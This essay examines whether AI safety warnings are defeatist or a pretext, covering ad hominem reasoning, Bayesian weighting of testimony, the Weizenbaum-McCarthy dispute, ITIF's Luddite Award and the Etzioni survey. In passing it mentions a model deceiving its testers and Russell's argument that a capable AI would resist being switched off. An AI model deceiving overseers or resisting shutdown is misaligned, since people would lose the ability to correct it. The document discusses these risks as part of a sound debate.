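# The charge that AI safety concerns are defeatist or a pretext, and the replies to it

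## What the two charges say, and what a motive can prove

AI safety is the field of research and policy that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from discrimination and fraud to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Opponents can dispute a warning about such a harm directly, for example by arguing that the systems are too weak to cause it. Often, though, they respond with a claim about the person who gave the warning. Two such claims recur in the debate about AI.

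Critics who call safety concerns defeatist claim that raising a risk amounts to assuming that people cannot solve it. They usually grant that the worried person is sincere, but think that person has too little confidence in engineers, institutions or human ingenuity. Critics who call the concerns a pretext claim that a stated worry about harm hides another aim, such as stopping a technology or gaining an advantage. The two charges are in tension when made against the same speaker, because a defeatist believes in the danger too readily, while someone using it as a pretext need not believe in it at all.

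The defeatism charge may be true of someone who thinks that nobody will ever make advanced AI safe, but that person's pessimism doesn't show that the danger is absent. If the person is right, the danger is larger than most people suppose. If the person is wrong, the mistake is about the remedies, and an opponent can expose it by naming a remedy that works. Pessimism does matter if the person expects the worst of every new machine, because such a person would have warned about AI whatever the facts were. The defeatism charge then becomes an accusation of bias, and the analysis of motives below applies to a gloomy temperament as much as to a financial interest.

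### The motives that the pretext charge ascribes

Motive attribution means explaining what someone says by what they are supposed to want. In the AI debate the pretext charge ascribes five main motives:

- To stop the technology. The speaker dislikes AI, or technical change in general, and safety is a respectable reason for opposing it.
- To shut out competitors. A company that already has large models asks for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.
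- To advertise a product. Software that could endanger the world must be very capable, so the warning doubles as a boast to customers and investors.
- To distract from present harms. Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the damage that AI systems do now.
- To gain political control. Campaigners or officials want power over companies, research or speech, and a frightening danger gives them grounds to ask for it.

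Some of these motives conflict. A company would not want AI stopped if it wanted to sell more of it, or to shut out competitors and have the market to itself. Advertising, exclusion and distraction are easier to combine, and one firm could pursue all three in a single speech.

An accuser can avoid the conflict by attributing different motives to different people, so that the campaigner wants a ban and the executive wants a monopoly. That version is coherent, but it needs separate evidence for each speaker, because proof of the executive's motive doesn't establish the campaigner's. Nearly everyone who speaks in public about AI stands to gain money, influence or attention from being heard, so it is easy to find a possible motive for almost any speaker. Finding one falls well short of showing that it produced the warning.

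### The circumstantial ad hominem and the genetic fallacy

This kind of reply is called an ad hominem argument, which uses negative facts about a person or their situation against the view they defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a circumstantial form, in which the critic alleges that self-interest rather than good evidence supports the position. Its example is industrialists who produce studies showing that their factories' pollution is within the law. A reader may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but they may still be sound.

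Douglas Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, defined the circumstantial form more narrowly. In his scheme, a person's conduct shows a commitment to the opposite of what they argue, which casts doubt on their sincerity. The critic concludes that the argument has lost some or all of its plausibility. Walton's standard case is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The pretext charge can allege self-interest ("They say it because it pays") or inconsistency ("If they believed it, they would stop building it"). Companies that warn about AI while developing it are obvious targets for the charge of inconsistency. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discussed a related move, in which a critic claims that an adversary's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view at all.

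Walton treated such arguments as fallacies only in some cases, and he attached questions to the scheme to test each use of it. Is there a real inconsistency, and could the speaker explain it? (The parent might answer that nicotine is addictive, which explains the smoking and strengthens the advice.) Does the speaker's argument depend on the speaker's credibility? Does the critic conclude only that this credibility is open to doubt, or that the speaker's claim is false? The last two questions matter most in the AI debate.

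The genetic fallacy is broader, because it concerns where a belief came from and need not involve an attack on the person who now holds it. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines it as arguing for a conclusion solely from origin. Someone who rejects a worry about AI because it first appeared in science fiction reasons this way, though the worry may have gained good evidence since. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the usual account of the error to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context in which people discover an idea and the context in which they justify it.

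Dowden, in *Genetic Fallacy*, gives the example of a president who dismisses a senator's question about who is responsible for a crisis by calling the senator's charges politically motivated. Dowden classes the reply as both an ad hominem, because it attacks the senator's character, and a genetic fallacy, because it attacks the origin of the complaint. The reply also avoids the question. The senator may well have had political motives, but the president may still be responsible for the crisis.

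The philosopher Hitchcock rejects the label of fallacy. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, he argues that a fallacy must be a mistake people actually make, and that people who allege bias seldom make the one described in textbooks. He holds that their purpose is to put the audience on guard, which is legitimate. His evidence is a small set of letters, speeches and published remarks, too few to show how people usually argue. Hitchcock agrees with the textbooks that it would be an error to treat an allegation of bias as proof that a position is wrong, and the two sides differ mainly over how often people make that error.

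### Arguments and testimony

Whether a motive matters depends on what the hearer has to take on trust. Suppose a researcher publishes an experiment in which an AI model deceives its testers, and releases the model, code and data. A competent reader can rerun the experiment and check each step of the argument without relying on the researcher's character. The result will be the same even if the researcher owns shares in a safety company or dislikes computers.

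Now suppose a company announces that a model it has not released did the same thing in a private test. Outsiders have only the company's testimony, so it is sensible to ask who is speaking, what they know and what they gain by being believed. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) draws the same distinction with medical advice, which should be received differently from a doctor than from an anonymous blog.

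When a technical paper gives a warning, a specialist can check its argument, but a legislator must treat it as testimony and accept or reject it based on its source. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, illustrate this with two pieces of advice. In one, a man urges a friend to invest in his company, and a third person objects that the man is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor tells a patient to give up smoking, and a third person objects that the doctor smokes. The first objection is useful to a friend who has no inside knowledge of the company. The second is nearly worthless because everyone already knows from other sources that smoking is harmful.

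Even when the hearer can check an argument, a speaker with a stake in the conclusion may present sound evidence and leave out the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Oswald and Herman on how a persuader who knows more than the audience can present evidence for a conclusion and withhold evidence against it. For example, ten published experiments may all survive checking while twenty others remain unpublished. A motive is a good reason to look for the unpublished experiments, but it cannot show that they exist.

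### How much a warning should change a belief

Probability theory makes the point about testimony exact. Bayes' rule describes how a person should revise a belief on receiving new evidence. Let $R$ stand for "the risk is serious" and $W$ for "this person warns of it". In odds form the rule is:

$$\frac{P(R \mid W)}{P(\text{not } R \mid W)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(W \mid R)}{P(W \mid \text{not } R)}$$

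The left side is the odds, given the warning, that the risk is serious. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the warning. The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the warning if the risk is serious divided by its probability if the risk is not serious.

Suppose a hearer starts with a probability of 0.2 that some risk from AI is serious, which gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An informed person with nothing to gain would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A warning from this person multiplies the hearer's odds by 4, from 0.25 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

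Another speaker profits from warning, and would warn with probability 0.8 whether or not the risk is real. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 0.25 and the probability stays at 0.2. More speakers of this kind would not change that. Hahn and colleagues point out that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 has no impact, and their calculations show that this holds however much of it arrives. Warnings from two disinterested people who reached their views independently would raise the probability to 0.8.

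The warning from the speaker who profits does not lower the estimate either. A listener who thought this speaker was disinterested would have moved to 0.5, and should return to the original 0.2 on learning of the profit. To lower the estimate further, an accuser would have to show that the speaker is more likely to warn when the risk is unreal than when it is real. A financial interest alone does not establish such systematic lying, so proving a motive can cancel the testimony without showing that the claim is false.

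A sincere warning can still be weak evidence. The rule depends on how likely the speaker is to warn when the risk is real and when it is not, and an honest person whose hopes or income have shaped their reading of the evidence may warn in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Thagard's account of motivated inference, in which people's goals unconsciously drive how they select and weigh evidence. Showing that a speaker really believes the warning therefore answers an accusation of lying but not one of bias. But a speaker with an interest in warning is rarely wholly indifferent to the facts. If the profiteer warns with probability 0.9 when the risk is real and 0.6 when it is not, the ratio is 1.5, and the hearer should raise the probability of the risk from 0.2 to about 0.27. A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests may deserve more weight than that.

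Oaksford and Hahn work out a similar case where the hearer is unsure whether a source is reliable. They assume that an unreliable source is equally likely to assert a claim or its opposite. In their example, a hearer first trusts the source almost completely, then decides it has only an even chance of being reliable. If the hearer had no prior view, the probability they give the claim should fall from 0.995 to 0.75. If they already gave the claim a probability of 0.8 before hearing the source, it should fall only from 0.999 to 0.92. Attacks on a source therefore have the most force with people who know little about the subject, which on AI means most of the public and many legislators.

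Oaksford and Hahn also tested how people respond to such attacks. Thirty-two psychology students read dialogues in which one speaker had heard a third person make a claim and another speaker then attacked that person. The students rated how convinced the first speaker should be before and after the attack. Where the first speaker had begun with a strong belief in the claim, a circumstantial attack lowered the average rating from 0.68 to 0.51. A control attack that was clearly not a fallacy, on a scientist who claimed integrity after tampering with her results, lowered it from 0.77 to 0.54. Oaksford and Hahn found no reliable difference between the two, though they used only one example of each kind. In earlier experiments that they summarise, van Eemeren and colleagues asked instead how reasonable such arguments were, and people judged ad hominem attacks less reasonable than a legitimate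 reply. Together, the studies suggest that an attack can seem unfair to people and still persuade them. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can have this effect even when the listener recognises that the attack is irrelevant.

### People who profit from denying a risk

The same rule applies to speakers on both sides. Suppose the starting figure is again 0.2 and each speaker either warns of the risk or denies it. If a person profits from denial and would deny the risk with probability 0.8 whether or not it is real, their denial should leave the hearer's estimate at 0.2.

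| Speaker | Probability of the statement if the risk is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Hearer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested, warns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Profits from warning, warns | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Disinterested, denies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | about 0.06 |
| Profits from denial, denies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

A financial interest thus weakens the word of an investor in AI companies who calls the danger imaginary, just as it weakens that of a safety campaigner whose salary depends on the danger. But if the investor gives a technical reason why a certain failure cannot happen, that reason can be checked like anyone else's, whatever the investor's motive.

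Hitchcock describes a similar case from climate science. In 2005 Howard Barker, a cloud physicist at the Meteorological Service of Canada, told an audience that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark usually serves as a warning to scrutinise the opponent's argument. Barker agreed that he had meant it that way. He had wanted his listeners to note an author's affiliation as well as the quality of the citations. But in answer to a question that day, he had gone further and said that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth.

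## Warnings labelled as opposition to technology, 1976 to 2016

The Luddites were English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century in the name of Ned Ludd, a labourer who may have been a legend. Parliament made the offence punishable by death in 1812. According to *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a February 2016 commentary in ACM Ubiquity, they broke machines that realistically threatened to put them out of work, but did not object to all innovation in the textile industry. In a passage reprinted there, the economist Paul Krugman granted that mechanisation eventually raised British living standards, but doubted whether typical workers gained anything in the early stages and thought that many clearly lost.

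Many people call anyone who is slow to adopt a new device a Luddite. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has given an annual Luddite Award, uses the word more harshly. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015) gives ITIF's definition as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". On that definition, a person who warns about a technology is a Luddite only if they also want to hold back its introduction. Critics who apply the word because of the warning alone assume an aim they would need to prove.

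### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

AI researchers were already accusing each other of something similar in the 1970s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written ELIZA in the mid-1960s, a simple program that imitated some of a therapist's conversation. The reactions shocked him. People wanted to talk to it in private, and therapists suggested automating therapy with such programs, according to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what computers should not do.

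Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarised the book's argument as follows: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe; and it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding human problems and empathy for them. Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to give up projects that he thought represented "an attack on life itself", projects that substituted for respect, understanding and love between people, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee.

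John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". In a draft from March 1976, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum was using computer science to support three critics of technological society, Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, who contended that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he believed. McCarthy thought that the book, read literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally.

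Besides objecting to the book's reasoning, McCarthy made two remarks about its origins. He wrote that it "owes much in rhetorical style and political presupposition to the new left", the radical movement that had opposed the Vietnam War. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy also warned outside observers that a struggle over academic appointments and tenure at MIT had motivated the book. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that McCarthy was using "new left" the way people had used "pinko" and "commie" not long before. He called the remark about appointments bizarre and absurd, and the tactic indecent.

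McCarthy (1976) responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He listed his evidence for the political remark, which included a chapter title about the "imperialism of instrumental reason" and a passage that associated logical thinking with American policy in Vietnam. He conceded that the remark was not central and would have to go unless he could make the point more clearly. A few lines later he refused to drop it, because he wanted to defend the Defense Department against Weizenbaum's attacks. His evidence suggests that Weizenbaum disliked the war, but it has no bearing on whether a computer can understand a patient.

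McCarthy agreed to reword his remark about academic politics, and he changed the accusation when he did. He now argued that the book would help MIT's linguists to go on appointing only their own followers, "whether Weizenbaum intends it specifically or not". He also argued that Weizenbaum was helping the technology assessment movement, which he believed wanted power of approval over scientific work. Both claims are about the book's effects, so readers can test them without knowing Weizenbaum's motives. McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to a debate, and offered to leave out the Defense Department, the intellectual sources of either man's views, and academic politics.

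Weizenbaum held that a computer must learn about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence would always be alien to certain human affairs. McCarthy countered that people who can neither see nor hear still develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Weizenbaum also feared that computer psychotherapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he compared it to lobotomy, which "cures" but also does harm. McCarthy thought such a program was premature until researchers understood mental processes better, but he asked why it should be immoral to try to build one if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects.

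The exchange also contains an early form of the defeatism charge. McCarthy had taken Weizenbaum to say that researchers should give up on a problem if they had not solved it in twenty years. Weizenbaum denied this and quoted page 198 of his book, where he had written that it would be wrong to argue that computers cannot do something "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance". He added that he had set no limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. McCarthy accepted that the book contained such passages, but replied that it paired many of its assertions with counter-assertions. Weizenbaum has the stronger case on this point, since the passages he quoted are explicit. But McCarthy's complaint about inconsistency was not just an offended researcher's irritation, since Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after it appeared in German, also found it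 sweeping and contradictory, as well as backward-looking.

Weizenbaum attributed motives too. In the book he had written of scientists who "prattle on about 'knowledge for its own sake'" for self-serving ends, and McCarthy asked him to name the prattlers in computer science. In his response, Weizenbaum twice attributed McCarthy's reading of the book to a preoccupation with power. McCarthy also asked whether scientists did not have some reason to fear the consequences of Senator Kennedy reading that passage. He worried that a colleague's rhetoric would make researchers lose political support, and ITIF had the same worry forty years later.

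Buchanan, McCarthy's colleague at Stanford, disagreed with Weizenbaum almost as much but did not speculate about Weizenbaum's motives for writing the book. He objected that nearly any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects, so Weizenbaum's rule would forbid far too much. He was also distressed that Weizenbaum had questioned the need to give any reason for stopping dangerous research. He asked how the public and its legislators could make informed decisions if scientists did not explain their own.

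Buchanan also granted that programs were often so complex that no one understood the basis for their decisions, and that managers and physicians had given up some of their responsibility to them. He wanted competent managers who understand that basis and stay willing to override the program, and programs that can show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. He preferred the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in his view had raised the same concerns less angrily and wanted to divide the work sensibly between people and computers. Proposing remedies is a far better answer to pessimism than calling someone a pessimist. Weizenbaum could have disputed on technical grounds whether Buchanan's remedies would be enough.

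McCarthy seems not to have softened his review much. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that McCarthy appeared disinclined to modify it or, in Weizenbaum's preferred word, "correct" it.

Weizenbaum denied being anti-technological or anti-scientific. He said he wanted people to understand what they lost through their commitment to technology and to look for ways to reduce the losses they thought too great. He did want some research to stop, but he said so in the book and identified the projects he had in mind, so critics had no hidden aim to expose.

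### The open letters and the Luddite Award

In 2015 thousands of AI researchers endorsed two open letters. One called for research into keeping future AI systems safe and beneficial, which would leave AI development free to continue. The other sought to prevent one use of AI by calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which operate beyond meaningful human control.

On 21 December ITIF announced ten nominees for its 2015 Luddite Award and invited the public to vote. ITIF (2015) began the list with "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", naming Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them. Advocates of a ban on "killer robots" were a separate nominee. The other eight were largely unrelated to either, and included the paper industry for opposing electronic labelling, several American states for limiting automatic licence plate readers, and the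 governor of California for vetoing radio tags in driving licences.

The alarmists won with 27 per cent of the vote. In its statement on the result, ITIF described them as a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who had stirred up fear and hysteria. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported the result on 19 January and connected it mainly to the weapons letter. He also wrote that Musk and Hawking had not been named directly as nominees, but ITIF had named both in its December announcement. The announcement also treated the weapons campaign separately from the supposed apocalypse.

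A 27 per cent share in an open poll with ten options shows which nominee the participants liked least, but it isn't evidence about whether the winners were wrong. According to ACM Ubiquity, the main winner the previous year had been the state governments that stopped Tesla from selling its electric cars directly to customers. Musk ran Tesla, so within twelve months ITIF had applied the Luddite label first to governments that blocked his company's sales and then to him.

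In the January statement, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that alarmists' science-fiction doomsday scenarios spook policymakers and the public, which is likely to erode support for AI research, development and adoption. His example was Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", which he said had taken AI two steps back. ITIF added that unnecessary panic could discourage public and private investment, and that alarm distracts attention from the enormous benefits AI can offer. Atkinson expected AI to raise productivity, create jobs and increase wages, so he concluded that society should accelerate AI development instead of raising fears about it.

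Each step of that argument is a claim about cause and effect, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. Dramatic warnings might frighten the public without influencing investors, or might lead investors to favour safer products. The statement contained no figures for any of the steps.

### Whether ITIF alleged a hidden aim

Atkinson also asked in January whether Musk and Hawking were themselves Luddites, and answered, "No, of course not". He called them pioneers of science and technology, and thought it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". His complaint was that they had demonised AI in the public imagination and so encouraged other people's neo-Luddite impulse, which a person can do with entirely honest intentions.

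The December documents are harsher. In the introduction to its nominee report, ITIF (2015) described a growing array of interests, "some economic, some ideological", that stubbornly opposed innovation. It said neo-Luddites "want to foil technological progress" and seek a world largely free of risk, innovation or uncontrolled change. Atkinson said the award was meant to show how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" can stifle progress. ITIF thus attributed motives to ten nominees at once. The attribution is fairly plausible for the paper industry, which has an obvious commercial reason to dislike electronic labels. ITIF identified no comparable interest for people worried about AI, and the two most famous of them had built careers on science and technology.

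On this evidence, ITIF did not make the pretext charge. Even in December, it accused people of opposing innovation for bad reasons, but not of inventing the danger as cover for some other aim. "Misunderstood self-interest" implies that they are mistaken about what would benefit them. By January, Atkinson had withdrawn the accusation of bad reasons, at least for Musk and Hawking, and kept only the claim that they were having a harmful effect.

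ITIF came closer to the charge of defeatism, though the word "defeatist" does not appear in its two announcements, the report's introduction, or the reply by Russell and Tegmark. Atkinson said that everyone should replace neo-Luddism with "an attitude of risk-taking and faith in the future", so he evidently thought that worried people had too little of that faith. The report's introduction also directed readers to an online test of how much they supported technological progress. Musk and Hawking are still poor examples of defeatism, because Musk was paying for research on how to make AI safe, which would be a strange use of money for someone who thought the problem insoluble.

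### Russell and Tegmark's reply

The most direct answer, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), came on 24 December, three days after the nominations and before Atkinson's statement on the result. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and then president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large risks from technology. They found three main claims about AI in ITIF's report and answered each.

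They first replied to the claim that people promoting beneficial AI were Luddites and "AI detractors". They said that many of the world's leading AI experts had endorsed the agenda, and that ITIF had criticized Bill Gates and Musk by name, Musk only days after he had landed a rocket. (ITIF's announcement names Musk and Hawking but not Gates. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015), published on the day of the nominations, includes Gates.) By the same standard, they argued, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener would be Luddites, since both had pointed out that superhuman AI could cause problems for humanity. The movement's goal was to keep AI beneficial so that AI research could continue.

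Their list of names is good evidence against the label, and Atkinson's later concession about Musk and Hawking supports them. The list is weaker evidence for the warning itself, because Musk's success with rockets does not make him right about AI. Their description of the movement's goal matters more, because ITIF defined a Luddite as someone who wants to hold a technology back. The supporters of beneficial AI did not meet that definition, because they were asking for research. The campaigners against autonomous weapons did meet it, at least for one technology, because they openly called for a ban.

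Russell and Tegmark took ITIF to be claiming that an arms race in autonomous weapons was nothing to worry about and that trying to stop it would harm both the AI field and national security. They compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and argued that those bans had left both sciences flourishing and had not harmed American security. The comparison counters the idea that banning one use of a science must damage the whole field, but it cannot settle whether a ban on autonomous weapons would work, which depends partly on whether governments could detect violations.

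In the same passage they wrote that Atkinson appeared to suggest that researchers should hide potential risks to humanity so as not to endanger their funding. That goes further than his published statement. In January he objected to "inflammatory comments" and doomsday scenarios, and he mentioned Musk's spending on safety research with apparent approval. Yet he said that society should be accelerating AI "not raising fears about its destructive potential", and he made no exception for well-founded fears. A researcher who followed that advice would have to keep quiet about a real danger too.

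The last of the three claims was that long-term safety research is unnecessary and may reduce AI funding. Russell and Tegmark objected that ITIF gave no argument for calling it unnecessary. They quoted the report as saying it "should not be debatable" that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off", and replied that surveys of AI researchers produced estimates ranging from never to not very far off. They added that a distant date would not make the research pointless, because the hardest questions might take decades to answer. They clearly had the stronger position here, because ITIF could reasonably have argued for a late date but had no good reason to say the date wasn't debatable.

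Russell and Tegmark praised ITIF's record of opposing misguided policies that arise from ignorance of technology, and hoped it would return to that tradition. They did not guess at its motives. The ACM Ubiquity commentary condemns the award as ad hominem labelling and argues that the honest way to answer a distorted worry is to point out its errors. But it also suggests that ITIF was "perhaps" trying to please the few technology companies that provide most of its funding, and remarks that Atkinson has made no substantive contributions to science. It offers no evidence that the funding explains the award, and the remark about Atkinson is itself ad hominem.

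### Fear and funding

ITIF was right that fear can cost a field its funding. Russell and Tegmark likewise warned that localised failures of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", might weaken public confidence and slow AI research. Atkinson blamed the threat to funding on people who talked about accidents, while Russell and Tegmark expected it to come from accidents that nobody had worked to prevent, though both views could be right.

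ACM Ubiquity gives an example of public hostility affecting research, through ridicule rather than fear. From 1975 to 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave monthly Golden Fleece Awards for waste of public money, often to government-supported research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, argued that the awards had a serious chilling effect because people who feared public humiliation took fewer risks. If he was right, ITIF's use of public ridicule could itself discourage innovation.

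ITIF also had a fair point about language. A legislator can't learn from talk of demons which systems are dangerous or what to do about them, and a false alarm does harm even when everyone who raises it is sincere. ACM Ubiquity partly agrees, and calls certain fears about genetically modified food and vaccination unsubstantiated or bogus.

The evidence on AI funding went against ITIF. Russell and Tegmark wrote in December 2015 that AI had received more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate had intensified. They cited 10 million dollars from Musk and 15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research on beneficial AI, and a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory to which Musk was a major contributor. In these cases worry about AI seems to have brought money into the field. Funding did not collapse after the award, and over the next decade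 companies spent far more on AI than they had before it.

The rise in investment does not quite refute Atkinson, who could answer that investment would have risen faster if nobody had frightened the public. Testing his claim would require comparing investors, agencies or countries that were more and less exposed to the warnings, to see whether the more exposed ones spent less. ITIF's statement cited no such comparison.

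## The reply that harms must be raised before they can be solved

In September 2016 another critic, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignored what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. His main target was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine much more intelligent than people could do enormous harm, and that researchers should start working well in advance on how to control one.

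Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had replied to the Luddite Award a year earlier, answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They called the complaint nonsense and compared it to telling nuclear engineers who analyse meltdowns that they are "failing to consider the potential benefits" of cheap electricity.

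### Etzioni's survey

Most of the exchange concerned a survey of experts. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, an association of AI researchers sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf, asking when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

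Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, though he was plainly worried. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers what effect human-level machine intelligence would have. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that it would be bad or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell are clearly right on this point, because a forecast of when something will arrive does not show what it will do. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change.

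Dafoe and Russell also accused Etzioni of attacking Bostrom personally "under the pretext of disputing his survey results". Etzioni had quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he apologised for doing so in a response on 2 November. The complaint about the quotation was fair. But by calling the survey a pretext, Dafoe and Russell were themselves attributing a motive to Etzioni, which their criticism of the survey did not require.

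The remaining disagreement was mostly about timing. Inverse reported Etzioni's view that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. In a later article, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he proposed watching for early signs such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Russell replied to this kind of view, as he and Tegmark had replied to ITIF, that a solution might take a long time to prepare. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work.

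### The argument as premises

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, extended the nuclear comparison. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had told Elon Musk that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers were "against electricity", and argued that Zuckerberg and Etzioni had the relationship between risks and benefits backwards. He said that there is a danger to discuss because AI's benefits give people a reason to build it, and that there will be no benefits if people fail to control the risks.

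The comparison shows that someone can study how a technology fails without opposing it. It doesn't show that warning the public does any good. Safety engineers mostly work inside the industry, on reactors whose physics they understand, whereas a public warning about AI also reaches voters, investors and rival governments. To conclude that people ought to warn, one needs three premises:

1. The harm will not correct itself in the ordinary course of development.
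2. Work can reduce it.
3. Warning brings more of that work than it destroys of the technology's benefit.

The third premise compares two different things, so it helps to put both in terms of value. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the disaster if nobody warns, $p_1$ its probability if somebody does, $L$ the loss the disaster would cause, and $C$ the benefit that people forgo because the warning frightened them. Warning is worthwhile when:

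$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > C$$

A warning that lowers the probability of a disaster from 10 to 8 per cent is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than fifty times as much harm as the fear the warning causes. For human extinction, almost any reduction would seem to be enough, which is why critics dispute the probabilities rather than the arithmetic.

Russell defends the first premise by arguing that designers give AI systems a fixed objective, and that nobody can write down everything people care about. A more capable machine pursues the incomplete objective more effectively, so the harm grows as AI advances. Such a machine would also resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its objective if it were off. Etzioni and others who expect ordinary engineering to handle such problems dispute this premise.

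A defeatist rejects the second premise, so anyone who defends warnings in this way has to believe that effort can solve the problem. Russell said directly that the risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable". He also turned the charge of defeatism against a 2016 report by a panel of AI experts. The report had called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible, which Russell described as "betting against human ingenuity". He and Dafoe had already told the story of Lord Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

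### Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and modified food

The third premise is the hardest to establish by reasoning alone, but other technologies offer some evidence. The most favourable case is recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety grew. By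 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The warning thus delayed research in a few areas by some months and did not prevent a large industry from developing. It also frightened some outsiders, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a temporary moratorium of its own on some of the work at Harvard and MIT. But the people who raised the danger were also the ones who could reduce it, and they had specific precautions to propose. AI developers agree less about which precautions would be enough, and they face more commercial pressure than molecular biologists did in 1974.

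Russell's own example of nuclear power supports his argument less clearly. He argued that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed the industry. As evidence, he noted that the net capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl. If accidents caused that decline, better safety work would have preserved the benefits of nuclear power. But high construction costs and cheap gas also discouraged new reactors in those years, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of accidents.

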